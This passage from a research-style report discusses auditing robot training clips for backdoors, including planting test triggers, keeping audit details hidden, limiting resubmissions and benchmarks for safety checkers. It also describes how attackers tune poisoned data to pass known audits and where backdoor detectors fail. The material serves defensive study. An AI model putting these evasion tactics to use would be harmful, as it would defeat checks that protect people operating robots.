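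The trial policy should run in a conventional simulator or on a real robot. A world model could easily fail to show how a change as small as an added sticker affects the policy. Using the generator that produced the clips would be worse, because a poisoned generator might show the robot succeeding when it would actually fail.

A clean result is more informative if the laboratory knows that its audit can find a backdoor. To check this, the laboratory can plant one in a copy of the batch, for example by adding clips in which the arm pauses beside a blue card, and ask an auditor who doesn't know about the card to search the copy for backdoors. *TMT* (2026), which tests backdoor detectors for robot policies, reports a trigger detection rate and a false-rejection rate. A laboratory could report both rates for its audit by running it on several poisoned and clean copies.

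A small trial policy may fail to learn a backdoor that a larger one would learn from the same clips. If the laboratory plans to train a much larger policy, it should repeat the tests on the larger policy before using it.

### Attackers who know the tests

An attacker who has read about an audit can design the poisoned data to pass it. If the cut-off for position errors is 2 cm, the attacker can keep the error to 1.5 cm. If the auditor tests only objects as possible triggers, the attacker can use a change in lighting instead.

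Researchers already test new attacks against known defences. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) evaluates its attacks on a small robot policy, SmolVLA, against STRIP, a defence that repeats the trigger, and a measure of how far the policy's actions shift. Testing a defence against old or careless attacks can therefore make it look better than it is. Many defences against poisoning in language models have been tested only against poisoned examples chosen at random or by simple rules. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) finds that such tests can greatly underestimate the danger from an attacker who chooses the examples carefully. Selecting the examples for one small benchmark took about 76 GPU-hours, an amount of computing that many attackers could obtain.

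Keeping part of the audit secret makes it harder for an attacker to tune the data to pass. The laboratory can publish the kinds of test it runs but hold back the candidate objects, camera positions, random seeds and exact cut-offs. It can also reserve a second tracker and a judge from another developer for the final check. Someone who knows the general method can still make a good guess at the hidden details.

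Held-back tests lose their value if a supplier can resubmit indefinitely. Suppose each version of a poisoned dataset has a 5% chance of passing, and the supplier submits 20 versions. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The laboratory should limit resubmissions, avoid telling the supplier which test failed, and replace some of the held-back tests after each round.

Independent tools help even if the attacker knows about them, because the data must pass several tests with different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues say that when a world model is used as a safety checker, its backup must be independent of it, since otherwise the two can share the same corrupted state or prediction. For the same reason, the models that audit a generator's clips should be independent of the generator.

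### A protocol for testing attacks and defences

The audit above tests one batch. To find out whether such an audit works in general, researchers have to try it against many attacks and compare the results. Liu and colleagues propose a four-step protocol for experiments on robots with world models:

1. State where the attack enters and what it corrupts. For the yellow sticker, the entry point could be the generator's training data, and the target would be the predicted effect of the arm's actions.
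2. For every attacked run, log the predicted future, the safety decision and what the robot did. This separates a wrong prediction from a wrong action, and shows how often a checker approved something dangerous.
3. Include attacks that adapt to the defence, and search for the robot positions, layouts and lighting in which they work best. An average over many conditions can hide an attack that succeeds in only a few.
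4. Keep testing after the attack has ended. Corrupted experience or training data may still influence the robot, so researchers should report how long detection and recovery took.

For generated demonstrations, the last step could mean deleting the poisoned clips, training the policy further on clean data, and testing it again beside the sticker. Liu and colleagues say the protocol needs better logs but no new infrastructure. That seems a little optimistic for the third step, since designing a good adaptive attack can be a research project in itself.

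In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggest a useful additional check. Researchers would give a world model a fixed set of possible actions from the same starting state, then run those actions in an independent simulator or a controlled test. They would count how often the model predicted that a dangerous action was safe, and measure how much worse its highest-ranked action was than the best one available. Wang and colleagues found no established protocol of this kind in the work they reviewed.

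### The missing benchmarks

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues identified three gaps in the available benchmarks. No benchmark tested a world model's predictions under attack or measured how often a safety checker approves an action that turns out to be dangerous. Researchers also had no shared way to test attacks on training and feedback, including contamination from a poisoned generator. To test such attacks, Liu and colleagues want standard amounts of poisoned data, standard lists of triggers and a common measure of the harm to models trained on the data.

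The second gap partly closed in November, when Shan, Ma and colleagues released a benchmark of 300 questions about whether a robot's next movement will cause a hazard, such as a collision or a dropped object (*WAtcher*, 2026). The team ran every movement in a simulator and labelled it from recorded contacts and other physical events. In 101 pairs of questions, only the proposed movement differs, so a model can't answer both correctly from the starting scene alone.

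| Safety checker | Score |
|---|---|
| Safe-Guard, trained by the team on similar hazards | 94.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, without special training | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without special training | 63.3% |

The comparison favours Safe-Guard, which also received predicted images of the outcome. But the general models' scores suggest that a laboratory shouldn't rely on one of them alone to decide whether an action label is safe. The benchmark contains no attacks, so it measures a checker's ordinary mistakes, not ones caused by an attacker.

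Other recent work also compares predictions with real outcomes. Zhang and colleagues do this for robot failures, again without attacks. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) checks risk predictions against recorded runs of language-model agents and finds that relying more on the predictions doesn't steadily improve safety. *DreamTrue* provides defect labels for 44,900 videos from several world models, which could help laboratories test their judges.

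As of early December 2026, the other two gaps appear to remain open. No public benchmark seems to supply poisoned and clean video generators together with the clips they produce and the policies trained on those clips. Without such a benchmark, a laboratory has to build its own poisoned generator to test whether its audit would catch one.
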